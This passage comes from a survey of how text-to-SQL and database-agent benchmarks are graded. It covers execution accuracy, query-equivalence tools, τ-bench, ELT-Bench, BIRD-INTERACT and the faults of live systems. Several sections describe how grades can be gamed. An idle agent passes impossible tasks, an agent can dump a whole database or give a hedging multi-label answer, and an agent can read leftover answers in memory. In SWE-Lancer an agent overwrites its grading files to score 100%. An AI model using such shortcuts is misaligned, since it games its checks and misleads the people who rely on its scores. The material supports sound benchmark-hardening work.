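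Graders run two queries on one test database and compare the results. Checking whether the queries return the same result on every possible database would be better, but that problem is undecidable in general, as An and Rigger point out in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026), so no program can solve it for every pair of queries.

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, define the check that BIRD uses:

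`EX(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, otherwise 0`

A predicted query scores 1 if it returns the same table as the gold query when both run on the test database, and 0 otherwise. Execution accuracy is the average of this score over all the questions.

A grader that compares results as sets ignores order and repeats, so a query still passes if it lists the ten largest customers in the wrong order or lists one of them three times. Other graders count repeats (database researchers call this bag semantics), and some also check the order of the rows when the gold query sorts them. "Execution accuracy" can therefore measure different things in different benchmarks. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers compare their systems under set and bag semantics.

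### A small example

Suppose a company keeps this table, called `shops`:

| shop | country | orders | returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bergen | Norway | 40 | 6 |
| Oslo | Norway | 60 | 20 |
| Tromsø | Norway | 12 | 3 |
| Malmö | Sweden | 25 | 4 |
| Turku | Finland | 18 | 1 |

A manager asks what share of orders customers returned at each Norwegian shop with more than 30 orders. The gold query is:

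`SELECT shop, 1.0 * returns / orders FROM shops WHERE country = 'Norway' AND orders > 30`

It returns Bergen with 0.15 and Oslo with 0.3333.

Suppose a model omits the country condition and writes only `WHERE orders > 30`. Its query returns the same two rows, because no shop outside Norway has more than 30 orders, and the grader marks it right. With six more orders in Malmö, the query would return three shops and the manager would get a wrong report. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes another common way that wrong queries pass by luck. When the test data is sparse, many wrong queries return an empty table, and they all pass if the gold query returns one too.

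Correct answers can also fail:

| Correct answer | Difference from the gold result | Same set of rows? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bergen, 40, 0.15; Oslo, 60, 0.3333 | An extra column with the number of orders | No |
| Oslo, 0.3333; Bergen, 0.15 | The order of the rows | Yes, but a grader that checks order fails it |
| Bergen, 0.15; Oslo, 0.33 | Rounding | No |
| Bergen, 15; Oslo, 33.33 | Percentages instead of fractions | No |

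The manager would accept any of these.

*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) measured both kinds of error on SQL with AI operators, which are functions inside a query that call a language model, for example to classify text. On BigQuery, execution accuracy accepted only 36% of the queries that people had judged correct and rejected 90.9% of the wrong ones. One wrong query lacked a required `DISTINCT`, which removes repeated rows, but passed because the test data happened to contain no repeats. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 36 queries, so they are rough. AI operators are probably an extreme case, since a language model may label the same text differently on two runs.

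### Spider 2.0 checks columns

Lei and colleagues designed Spider 2.0's scripts mainly to avoid false negatives from extra columns. Many of their naturally phrased questions do not specify which columns to return. Their "focused evaluation" compares columns instead of rows:

`score(v, v̂) = 1 if every column of v also appears in v̂, otherwise 0`

Here v is the gold table and v̂ is the agent's table. Each column is treated as a list of its values. The agent's table can have any number of extra columns, but extra rows cause a failure because they make every column longer.

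The annotators adjust the check for each question with two settings. `condition_cols` lists the gold columns that the agent's table must contain, and `ignore_order` determines whether row order matters. One question asks for a detailed report on how the "Magnificent 7", a group of large US technology stocks, have performed since the start of the year. The script looks for only two columns of the gold table, the ticker symbol and the change over that period, and it ignores row order. For other questions, the annotators can supply several gold tables, and the agent may match any of them.

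*Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, a later dataset derived from Spider 2.0, shows the settings for other questions. One question asks which day in March and April 2020, among days in a certain category, had the fastest growth in confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United States. The grader checks only the first gold column, so an agent that names the right day passes even if it reports the wrong growth rate. Another question has an empty list of columns, which presumably means the grader checks all of them.

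When the expected answer is text rather than a table, Spider 2.0's scripts search the agent's response for it. If the answer includes numbers, the scripts extract the numbers from the response and compare them to four decimal places by default. Annotators can change that precision and turn on a separate option for percentages. Lei and colleagues list no such settings for tables, so any numeric tolerance for tables must be fixed in the code. In the shop example, the table with an extra column would pass, and so would the reordered one if `ignore_order` is on. The table of percentages would fail unless the annotators had supplied a second gold table in percentages.

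The same leniency lets some wrong answers pass. An agent may not know whether "share returned" means a share of orders or a share of revenue. If it includes a column for each, it passes, and the manager has to guess which one is right. A report on the Magnificent 7 with correct changes but wrong share prices also passes, because the script doesn't check the prices.

Checking each column separately leaves a less obvious gap. Suppose an agent swaps the two shares and reports 0.3333 for Bergen and 0.15 for Oslo. The shop column is right, and the share column has the right values in the wrong order. If the script ignores order within each column, as the formula suggests, this wrong table passes.

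Lei and colleagues argue that agents can hardly exploit their scripts, since the gold results come from long calculations. This argument is convincing for a table with hundreds of computed values but weaker for a question whose answer is one date. Lei and colleagues also tested the scripts on deliberately wrong results and on correct results in various formats. They report many fewer false negatives and no increase in false positives, but give no figures for either.

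The grading code can be faulty even when the rule is sensible. On 29 October 2025, Lei and colleagues announced that they had fixed a problem in the Spider 2.0 evaluation suite and updated the affected leaderboard scores. A score from before that date may differ from what the current scripts would give.

The data can also change. Some of Spider 2.0's databases are live, with tables that their owners update daily, but the gold answer is a saved file. A correct query can then fail because its newer result doesn't match the saved one. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, a blog post by a company that builds AI agents, recommends testing on fixed snapshots of the data and allowing for small numerical differences between database products.

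### DAB searches the agent's response

Agents on DAB answer in free text, so there is no table to compare. Ma and colleagues compute each reference answer from the clean data, before they damage it, and write a short Python script for each question. The script tidies the agent's response, for example by converting it to lower case, and then searches it for the reference answer. The rule depends on the kind of answer:

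| Kind of answer | What the response must contain |
| --- | --- |
| Number | A number within a set tolerance of the reference |
| Single value, such as a book title | The value, as part of the text |
| Name that people write in several ways | A name within a set edit distance of the reference |
| List | Every element of the reference list |
| Pairs, such as books and their ratings | Every book, with its rating close by in the text |

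Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The scripts allow a distance of about 20% of the answer's length on average. Ma and colleagues give the example of an exchange-traded fund, "Vanguard S&P 500 ETF", which some sources list with "VOO" at the end. The name has 20 characters, and adding a space and three letters takes 4 edits, or 20%. But changing 500 to 400 takes only one edit, and the S&P 400 is a different stock index. A threshold loose enough to accept the suffix would also accept that mistake.

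The rule for pairs requires each value to be near its own key, so it avoids the swapping problem in Spider 2.0's column check, at least when the text is well spaced.

All of these scripts accept a response that contains the complete right answer, even if it also contains wrong information. For example, one DAB question asks which stage a sales opportunity has reached and tells the agent to return only one of five labels. Under the published rule, an agent would pass if it responded, "The stage is Qualification, Discovery, Quote, Negotiation or Closed, depending on how one reads the tasks," because the response includes the right label.

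An honest agent has little reason to answer like that, but the rule for lists can also pass an ordinary mistake. Another question asks for the English-language books in the "Literature & Fiction" category whose ratings average exactly 5.0. An agent that forgets the language condition returns all the right books plus some in other languages, and its answer passes because it includes every book in the reference list. Forgetting a condition like this only adds items to the list, so on such questions DAB can't detect the mistake that passed by luck in the shop example.

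Ma and colleagues chose the rule because they wanted grading to be automatic and to give the same result every time. Detecting additional wrong content would require a person or a language model to judge each response. They also had two authors independently solve every question and test every script, and they loosened scripts that failed to recognize valid formats. These checks make false negatives less likely but don't address the false positives that the rule allows.

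Simple rules could catch some of these. Spider 2.0's check for text answers has an optional list of strings that must not appear in the response. For the sales question, that list could contain the other four labels. Such a list would not help much with the books, because nobody can list every wrong title in advance.

DABstep tells the agent what format to use and compares its short answer with a reference. For the shop question, the instructions might ask for only the names and shares, with the shares as fractions rounded to two decimal places. This settles in advance which columns to include and how to write the numbers, and a response that lists every shop fails. But an agent that does the analysis correctly and writes "15%" instead of "0.15" also fails. The score therefore measures both analysis and compliance with formatting instructions, and a reader can't separate the two.

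### Running the queries on other databases

More lenient matching does nothing about a wrong query that returns the right result by luck. To catch it, a grader has to run the query on different data. A method from 2020, called a distilled test suite, prepares several databases for this purpose. *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) describes how to build one:

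1. A program makes small changes to the gold query to produce "neighbours", which are similar but usually wrong queries.
2. It generates many databases with the same schema and random contents.
3. It keeps a database only if the gold query and some neighbour return different results on it, and no database already in the suite separates that pair.

A predicted query then has to return the same result as the gold query on every database in the suite. In the shop example, one neighbour would be the gold query without the country condition. To distinguish the two, the suite needs a database in which a shop outside Norway has more than 30 orders. A predicted query that omits the country condition would fail on that database.

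If a gold query has many conditions, hardly any random row meets them all, so the gold query and most wrong queries return nothing and appear equivalent. The 2022 paper therefore first searches for a database on which the gold query returns something. *SQLoom* (2026) instead starts with a sample of the real database. It duplicates rows, adds linked rows and moves values to the edges of the query's conditions, such as values around 2 for the condition `>= 2`. It keeps an altered database only if the two queries return different results on it and the data still obeys the schema's rules.

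These methods require a query that the grader can rerun. An agent on DAB submits only an answer, which it may have calculated partly in Python, so the grader would have to alter the data and make the agent repeat the whole task. Each attempt in DAB's experiments cost about a dollar on average, so this would soon become expensive. The methods are therefore practical mainly for text-to-SQL tests and for agents that submit their SQL.

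### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Formal tools use logic, instead of randomly generated data, to search for a database on which two queries give different results. Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt on such a tool, VeriEQL. VeriEQL treats every value in a small database as an unknown and translates both queries into logical formulas. It adds the condition that the two results differ and passes the formulas to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all of them at once. For example, a single row with an `id` of 2 is enough to separate `WHERE id > 1` from `WHERE id > 2`.

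If the solver finds such values, they form a database on which the queries disagree. If it proves that none exist, the queries are equivalent on all databases up to a chosen size. SpotIt allowed up to five rows per table, but going beyond three revealed few further differences.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten text-to-SQL methods on the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set, rechecking only queries that had passed BIRD's own test. The methods' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the top-ranked method dropped to third.

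These losses overstate how many wrong queries BIRD had passed, because the solver only shows that two queries differ, not which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences for the leading method by hand and found the predicted query at fault in only 26%. In the rest, the gold query was usually wrong, or the question had more than one reasonable reading. The leading method lost about 12.5 points, so if the sample is representative, only about 3 of those points came from wrong queries that BIRD had passed.

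Some of the differences also appear only on unrealistic data. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein et al., 2026) gives an example about bank accounts in districts where the average income is above 8,000 and no more than 9,000. The predicted query uses `> 8000`, but the gold query uses `BETWEEN`, which wrongly includes 8,000. The lowest income in BIRD's test data is 8,110, so both queries return the same result there. SpotIt separated them with a district whose average income is exactly 8,000, but it filled the text columns with strings such as "2147483648".

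SpotIt+ makes the solver use more plausible data. A program first looks for regularities in the test database, such as a column that contains only a few different values or is never empty. A language model then discards or loosens the regularities that are probably accidents of the sample. Without this second step, the solver would have used only incomes of 8,110 or more and missed the difference. The language model took about two and a half hours to review 6,264 regularities across all 11 databases, and this review only has to be done once.

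The following results come from four of the ten methods:

| Method | BIRD's own test | With SpotIt | With SpotIt+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL | 71.32% | 60.10% | 63.43% |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 60.89% | 63.56% |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 56.91% | 60.56% |
| SLM-SQL | 63.43% | 52.54% | 55.54% |

Across all ten methods, requiring plausible data reduced the losses from 8.7–12.5 points to 6.1–8.8 points. So roughly a third of the original losses depended on data that a real database is unlikely to contain.

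Half of the searches find a difference in under 0.6 seconds. The main limitation is that someone must first translate each SQL feature into logic. VeriEQL, with the extensions in SpotIt, can handle at least 93% of the query pairs on BIRD. Klopfenstein and colleagues tried the tool on 135 SQLite questions from Spider 2.0, and it could handle only about half of the pairs for GPT-5. It still found differences for 8 of the 57 queries that had passed the ordinary test. More than half of the queries it could not handle use window functions, which calculate a value for each row from related rows, such as a running total.

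Differences between SQL dialects make it harder to judge whether two queries are equivalent. An and Rigger give two queries for the average age of employees, one using `AVG` and the other dividing the sum of the ages by their count. For employees aged 20 and 21, the first query returns 20.5 in SQLite and the second returns 20, because SQLite drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. In MySQL both return 20.5, and in SQL Server both return 20. Whether the queries are equivalent depends on the database system, but VeriEQL wrongly treats them as equivalent everywhere.

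An and Rigger's tool, SQLWitness, avoids translation by running both queries on the actual database product. It fills small tables with a few basic values, such as 0, 1 and an empty value, plus the values in the queries and neighbouring values. For the shop question, it would try 29, 30 and 31 as numbers of orders. One shop outside Norway with 31 orders would then expose the missing condition. The tool stops after 19 rounds in a row that trigger no new behaviour in the queries.

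On 26,665 pairs of queries in four dialects, SQLWitness averaged 0.12 seconds per pair and found more differences than any formal tool An and Rigger tested. But it can't prove that two queries are equivalent, and it misses some differences. For example, it doesn't try negative numbers, so it can't distinguish sorting by longitude from sorting by the absolute value of longitude.

Ties cause trouble for every method that compares results. Suppose a question asks for the department with the fewest employees, and two departments tie. A query that asks for one row returns whichever department the database puts first, and another correct query may return the other one. If the test data in a benchmark contains such a tie, a correct answer can be marked wrong. An and Rigger found that ties like this were the main reason why formal tools reported differences that did not appear when the queries were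 run.

### Using several checks at once

No single rule avoids both kinds of error, so some researchers report scores under several. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) uses three versions of execution accuracy, from strict to relaxed. The relaxed version ignores column names, allows extra columns and tries every selection and order of columns, but still requires the right number of rows. The gaps between the three scores show how many failures come only from column order or extra columns.

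*SQLMorph* (2026) replaces the single pass or fail with two scores: the share of returned cells that are correct and the share of gold cells that the query found. The shop answer with an extra column has six cells, four of them correct, so it gets 67% on the first and 100% on the second. A developer can see from these scores that the query found everything but also returned extra cells.

The most complete collection is an open-source toolkit from IBM, which Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues describe in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (2026). It has more than twelve metrics, including four versions of execution accuracy:

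- The strict version requires the same result, with the rows in the same order if the question calls for sorting.
- The non-empty version does not count a match between two empty results.
- The subset version also allows missing or extra columns.
- The BIRD version follows BIRD's rules, so that scores remain comparable with its leaderboard.

A question can have several gold queries, and a prediction's score is the highest it gets against any of them. The toolkit can also put the gold query's choice of columns into the predicted query to test whether the rest of the query is right. It uses a language-model judge only when the other checks are inconclusive.

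Allowing missing columns is more lenient than Spider 2.0's rule. An answer that lists Bergen and Oslo without their shares could pass the subset check, even though the manager asked for the shares. Hassanzadeh and colleagues let users filter for answers on which two metrics disagree, which makes such cases easy to find, but someone still has to read them and decide which metric was right.

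## How are tasks that change a database graded?

When a task asks an agent to change a database, the grader inspects the database itself, because the agent's reply is weak evidence that it made the right changes. Each run starts from the same data. After the agent finishes, a script compares the resulting database with the one a correct solution would produce. The agent's steps usually don't matter, so it can look things up in any order, or correct its own mistake halfway through, and still pass.

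### Which checks catch damage?

Suppose a company keeps this table, called `customers`:

| id | name | city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Kari Hansen | Oslo |
| 2 | Kari Hansen | Tromsø |
| 3 | Per Olsen | Bergen |

A manager asks an agent to record that Kari Hansen in Oslo has moved to Bergen. The agent runs:

`UPDATE customers SET city = 'Bergen' WHERE name = 'Kari Hansen'`

This makes the requested change in row 1, but it also overwrites the city of the other Kari Hansen in row 2. Six possible checks give these results:

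| Check | Result | Catches the damage? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the agent's reply for "Bergen" | Found | No |
| Look up the city in row 1 | Bergen, as expected | No |
| Count the rows | 3, as expected | No |
| Count the customers in Bergen | 3 instead of 2 | Yes |
| Compare the whole table with a goal table | Row 2 differs | Yes |
| List every row that changed | Rows 1 and 2 instead of row 1 | Yes |

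Counting the customers in Bergen detects only some kinds of damage. If the agent had updated row 1 correctly but misspelled Per Olsen's name, the count would still be 2.

Comparing the whole table catches any damage, but it can also reject correct work. If the table had a column for the time of the last change, no two correct runs would produce the same table, so the script would have to ignore that column. A request can also have several acceptable outcomes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that the reference include every state a correct solution could reach. It also recommends that the reference cover the parts of the database that the agent should leave alone.

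Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use the last check in the table. Their program copies all the tables before and after the run and computes the difference:

`added = T_after \ T_before`

`deleted = T_before \ T_after`

Here `A \ B` means the rows in A but not in B. A row that keeps its key but has new contents counts as modified. The task writer then sets conditions on this list of changes. Each condition specifies a type of change, a table, the required values and the expected number of rows.

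For the manager's request, one condition would be that exactly one modified row in `customers` has the id 1 and the city Bergen. The damaged table would meet this condition, because row 2 has a different id and isn't counted. The task therefore also needs a condition that no other row has changed, and Agent-Diff's tasks can include conditions that forbid such side effects.

Agent-Diff has 224 tasks on copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one task, Box contains two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, and the agent has to delete the misfiled one. An agent that deletes the other copy still leaves the right number of files, so counting the files would not catch the mistake.

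### τ-bench and the agent that does nothing

An earlier test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), compares database states in customer service. The agent works for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a document with the company's rules and a set of functions that read or change the database, and it talks to a customer played by a language model. The score for a task is:

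`r = r_action × r_output`

`r_action` is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and `r_output` is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each is 0 otherwise, and an agent has to satisfy both conditions.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. The shop's rules allow the return or the exchange, but not both. She wants whichever saves her more money and asks how much each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

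An agent that damages an unrelated row would fail τ-bench's test, because the whole database has to match the expected result. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench ignores changes to unrelated data, but that doesn't fit the definition in the τ-bench paper.

The whole-database comparison works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instructions had not said what Mei Davis preferred, the simulated customer might have chosen differently on different runs. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times with an early agent, examined the tasks it rarely or never completed, and rewrote ambiguous instructions.

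The final state of the database also cannot show whether the agent broke a rule while doing the task. The shop's rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before processing a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such a run would pass.

They also introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, because a company needs an agent that works every time. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are:

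`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in four attempts out of five, its pass@2 is 100%, because every pair of attempts includes a success. Its pass^2 is 60%, because both attempts succeed in 6 of the 10 possible pairs. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

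*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which wrong steps cause failures on τ-bench. Each additional wrong step that changed the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the shop tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would reduce a 50% chance of success to about 7%. Some of this effect comes from the grading, which depends mostly on what the agent writes to the database.

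Some of τ-bench's tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer may ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that returns empty responses passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. On the airline tasks, that agent beat GPT-4o, which scored about 35%. Another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks require only that the agent's reply contain a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass them by printing the entire database.

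Others have since corrected many of τ-bench's tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) says that a revised version, τ-Bench Verified, repaired dozens of invalid tasks. Princeton University's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The faults include answer keys that break the airline's own rules and tasks set on dates that have already passed. A companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, offers the remaining 26 tasks as a separate test. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, added corrections to its own version in March 2026. Its *τ³-Bench* announcement credits outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and describes repairs to wrong expected actions, ambiguous tasks and loose grading criteria.

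The announcement doesn't mention the idle agent. Correct answer keys would not stop it from earning points, because leaving the database alone is the right response to an impossible request. A grader could also require certain actions, so that an idle agent would fail any task that needs one. According to Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of tests, the telecom tasks in τ-bench's second version check the agent's tool calls as well as the final state. A simpler precaution is to publish the idle agent's score next to the others, so that readers know how much an agent can score by doing nothing.

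### Comparing the tables a pipeline builds

Agents that do nothing are less of a problem on dbt tasks, because the tables the grader checks don't exist at the start. In Spider 2.0's dbt tasks, the agent submits a database file. A script compares the required tables in it with the gold tables and gives a score of 0 or 1.

This comparison detects the silent failure in the task on monthly recurring revenue, because the agent's table has "Expansion" where the gold table presumably has "upgrade". It misses problems outside the database. In the Salesforce task, the agent planned to edit the YAML file that specified its work, and a script that reads only the database would not detect that edit.

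In ELT-Bench, the agent must also fill the warehouse before it can build anything there. Jin and colleagues made the benchmark's 100 pipelines from 78 databases in BIRD and 22 in packages from Fivetran, a company that sells data-transfer software. Across all the pipelines, the agent must load 835 source tables and build 203 data models from them. Half of the pipelines need one data model, and 28 need three or more.

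Sixty of the pipelines use all five kinds of source, including a PostgreSQL and a MongoDB database. Jin and colleagues spent three to five hours preparing and checking each pipeline.

For each pipeline, the agent receives a project folder with:

- the addresses and passwords of the sources, the warehouse and the tools
- a description of every data model and its columns
- the column names and descriptions of the source tables
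- a starter file for Terraform, a tool that sets up software from configuration files
- documentation for Airbyte

In one pipeline, the agent has to build a table called `customers` with one row per customer. One column gives the date of the customer's most expensive order. The work goes as follows:

1. The agent writes Terraform files that describe each source, the Snowflake warehouse and the connections between them.
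2. It runs Terraform, which creates those connections in Airbyte and returns an identifier for each.
3. It uses the identifiers to start the copying jobs and waits for them to finish. A script that Jin and colleagues supply does the waiting, which saves calls to the model.
4. It sets up a dbt project for Snowflake and writes a query that ranks each customer's orders by price and keeps the date of the first.
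5. It runs dbt and looks at the finished table for mistakes that dbt did not report.

Many of the columns in ELT-Bench come from BIRD's questions. For example, one BIRD question is which film by the director Abbas Kiarostami has the highest average score. For the matching column in ELT-Bench, the agent has to find the best-rated film of every director.

This conversion leaves room for mistakes. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a column should be 1 if a director made "at least 10 movies" in a certain period, but their query tests for more than 10. An agent that follows the description would not match the reference for any director with exactly ten films. *ELT-Bench-Verified*, the 2026 re-run and audit of the benchmark, checked the reference data for faults.

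ELT-Bench reports two scores:

`loading success = pipelines with all source tables loaded / 100`

`transformation success = correct data models / 203`

To check data loading, the grader counts the rows of each source table in Snowflake and compares the count with the original. To check a data model, it sorts the table by a key, exports it and compares it with the gold table, allowing extra columns.

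Checking the row count would miss wrong values here, just as it missed the damage to Kari Hansen's record, but it does catch a common loading mistake. The sample configuration sets Airbyte to append a full copy of the source each time a job runs, so an agent that starts the same job three times turns 100 rows into 300. Spider-Agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repeated jobs this way on 12 of the 100 pipelines.

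In the original results from early 2025, the best agent was Spider-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It loaded all the data for 57% of the pipelines but correctly built only 8 of the 203 data models (3.9%). It averaged 89 steps and $4.30 per pipeline.

The agent loaded part of the data in another 34 pipelines, which earned no credit in the loading score. No single cause dominated its transformation failures. It ran out of steps on 28.7% of the data models, wrote faulty SQL logic for 24.3% and produced invalid actions for 21.7%.

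GPT-4o often failed at the loading stage because it wrote its configuration before reading the documentation. It read first in 27 pipelines and set the Snowflake password correctly in 21 of them. In the other 73 it wrote first, and it set the password correctly in only six. The agent corrected one mistake after Terraform reported it in an error message, but Terraform silently ignored other badly defined fields. GPT-4o was also inconsistent. It loaded 15% of the pipelines on a single attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts, but none in all five.

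### BIRD-INTERACT

The agent gets written instructions for what to build in ELT-Bench, but in *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) the request is incomplete and the agent has to ask for the missing details. The full version has 600 tasks, of which 410 are analytical questions and 190 require changes to the database, such as editing rows or creating tables and functions.

Each task has two parts. The first request contains planted ambiguities, about four per task. Some come from vague wording, such as "elderly people" without an age, and others from gaps in the documentation. For example, a user wants a ranking of museum-style objects that need "urgent care", which turns out to mean those with a high score called AVS. The entry that defines AVS is missing, so the agent has to ask the user a second question.

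If the agent solves the first request, it receives a follow-up. Some follow-ups depend on what the agent has just changed. For example, the first request might be to create a table of employees who earn more than 100,000, and the second to list the engineers in that table.

The benchmark has two modes. In the conversational mode, the model can ask a limited number of questions before it submits its SQL, and it gets one chance to correct a failed query. In the agentic mode, it chooses freely among nine actions, such as reading the documentation, running a query, asking the user or submitting an answer. Every action uses part of a budget. With the default settings, a task with four ambiguities allows seven rounds of questions in the conversational mode, or a budget of 20 units in the agentic mode.

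Huo and colleagues grade the two kinds of task differently. For analytical questions, a default script compares the results of the predicted and gold queries after removing rounding and `DISTINCT` from both. This allows for harmless differences, but it partly defeats the purpose of the test, because some of the planted ambiguities are about these same details, such as how many decimals the user wants. The default script doesn't penalize a model that never asks about them.

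For tasks that change the database, people wrote a separate script for each case. In the "urgent care" task, the agent has to create a function. The script runs the agent's SQL, calls the function and checks that it returns three particular objects in the right order with the right scores. Other scripts check that a table exists or that it has the expected number of rows. A script detects only the damage its author thought to look for, so if the agent's SQL also deleted an unrelated table, the "urgent care" script would still pass the agent.

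Huo and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, including these four:

| Model | Conversational: first part | Conversational: both parts | Agentic: first part | Agentic: both parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 14.50% | 8.67% | 29.17% | 17.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.33% | 14.17% | 27.83% | 12.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.00% | 16.33% | 20.33% | 10.33% |
| o3-mini | 24.00% | 15.83% | 19.83% | 8.50% |

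GPT-5 has the best agentic scores but the lowest score of all seven models on the first part of the conversational mode. It seems to score low there because it is weak at asking questions, since it did much better when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained.

Tasks that change the database were easier than analytical questions. In the agentic mode, GPT-5 solved the first part of 58.42% of the tasks that change the database and 15.61% of the analytical questions. Huo and colleagues attribute this to the standard patterns that such changes follow. The grading may also contribute, because an analytical answer has to match a complete result, while a change only has to pass a few chosen checks.

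### Keeping the simulated user from leaking answers

The simulated user needs access to the gold query, or it could not answer detailed questions consistently. A language model in this role may give away part of the query if the agent asks for it. To prevent this, Huo and colleagues split the user's reply into two stages. In the first, a language model only sorts the agent's question into one of three types:

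- The question is about a planted ambiguity. The reply then draws on the piece of the gold query that resolves it.
- The question is reasonable but not about a planted ambiguity. A program finds the relevant piece of the gold query.
- The question is improper, for example a request for the solution. The simulated user refuses to answer.

In the second stage, the model writes a reply of the chosen type.

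Huo and colleagues tested this on 2,100 questions labelled by experts, using another language model as the judge. Ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused, while the two-stage version mishandled as few as 2.7%. These are the extremes across underlying models, so the typical improvement may be smaller.

They also had human experts play the user for all seven models on 100 tasks. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the correlation between the models' success rates with human users and their success rates with simulated users rose from 0.61 to 0.84. This is an improvement, although seven models are few for estimating a correlation.

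### When nobody has written down the requirements

Every ambiguity planted in BIRD-INTERACT has an answer, but real customers often haven't decided what they want. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the records of a real project in which one engineer spent four months delivering a text-to-SQL system to a team inside a large company.

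Liu and colleagues extracted 17 requirements from the records, on matters such as acceptance criteria, data permissions and hardware. They also listed six decisions that the customer had left open, such as when to start measuring response time. A language model played the customer and began with a vague request. The agent could ask questions and request documents, and then had to submit a list of requirements. It was supposed to record the six decisions as open rather than guess.

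Fifteen models each did this ten times at three levels of vagueness. Overall, they recovered 60% of the withheld requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered the most, at 81.7%, and open-weight models recovered 42% to 49%. A more detailed opening request did not consistently help. The models that did well asked more questions, but only up to a point. Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 with 5.5 rounds of questions instead of 9.

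Of the 4,122 facts that the simulated customer disclosed, 21% never reached the final list of requirements. In one run, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the requirements but left out the response-time limit that the finished system had to meet.

A language model judged whether each requirement was in the list. It agreed with human reviewers on only 70.6% of these judgments, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

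In the second half of the study, agents had to train and deliver the text-to-SQL system. A system passed if it met three targets: at least 60% accuracy on a public test, no more than 10 compilation failures on 100 of the customer's own queries, and a response time under 15 seconds for 90% of queries. Two of eight runs met all three. One system built by Grok 4.7 scored 75.8% on the public test, but 13 of the customer's queries failed to compile. The human engineer's system met every target, with 79.9% accuracy and six compilation failures. These results come from one project, so the pass rate is weak evidence about other customers.

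### Live systems

Final-state grading assumes that each run starts from the same state and that the goal state stays valid. Live systems break both assumptions. For example, some of Spider 2.0's tables are updated daily. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in OSWorld, which tests agents on operating a computer. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Such changes can also make a task impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes web tasks that failed because a search engine no longer worked or a page required visitors to prove they were human.

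The outside software that tasks depend on can also change. *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. After the repairs, agents' scores rose by up to 12 points. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), tasks affected by changes in outside software were among those with the largest gains.

A live service also requires an account. ELT-Bench gives its agents the password to a real Snowflake account, so each research group has to supply and pay for its own account and accept that an agent can write to it. At $4.30 per pipeline, one run over all 100 pipelines costs $430 for the model alone. Huo and colleagues ran each model only once on BIRD-INTERACT because of the cost, so their results don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

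Data left over from one run can make the next run's score wrong. If an ELT-Bench agent appends 100 rows to a table that already holds 100 from an earlier attempt, it fails the row count even if it did everything right. Leftover data can also help an agent cheat. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a test of programming for graphics processors, which left the correct answers in memory where the agent's program could read them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports shortcuts in 24 tasks of another benchmark, AutoLab. Of these, 19 came from hidden state or faults in the evaluation process.

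The goal state needs protection too, since an agent that can change data might also change the reference it is graded against. In SWE-Lancer, a software engineering test, the grading files were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could still overwrite them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without doing any of the tasks.

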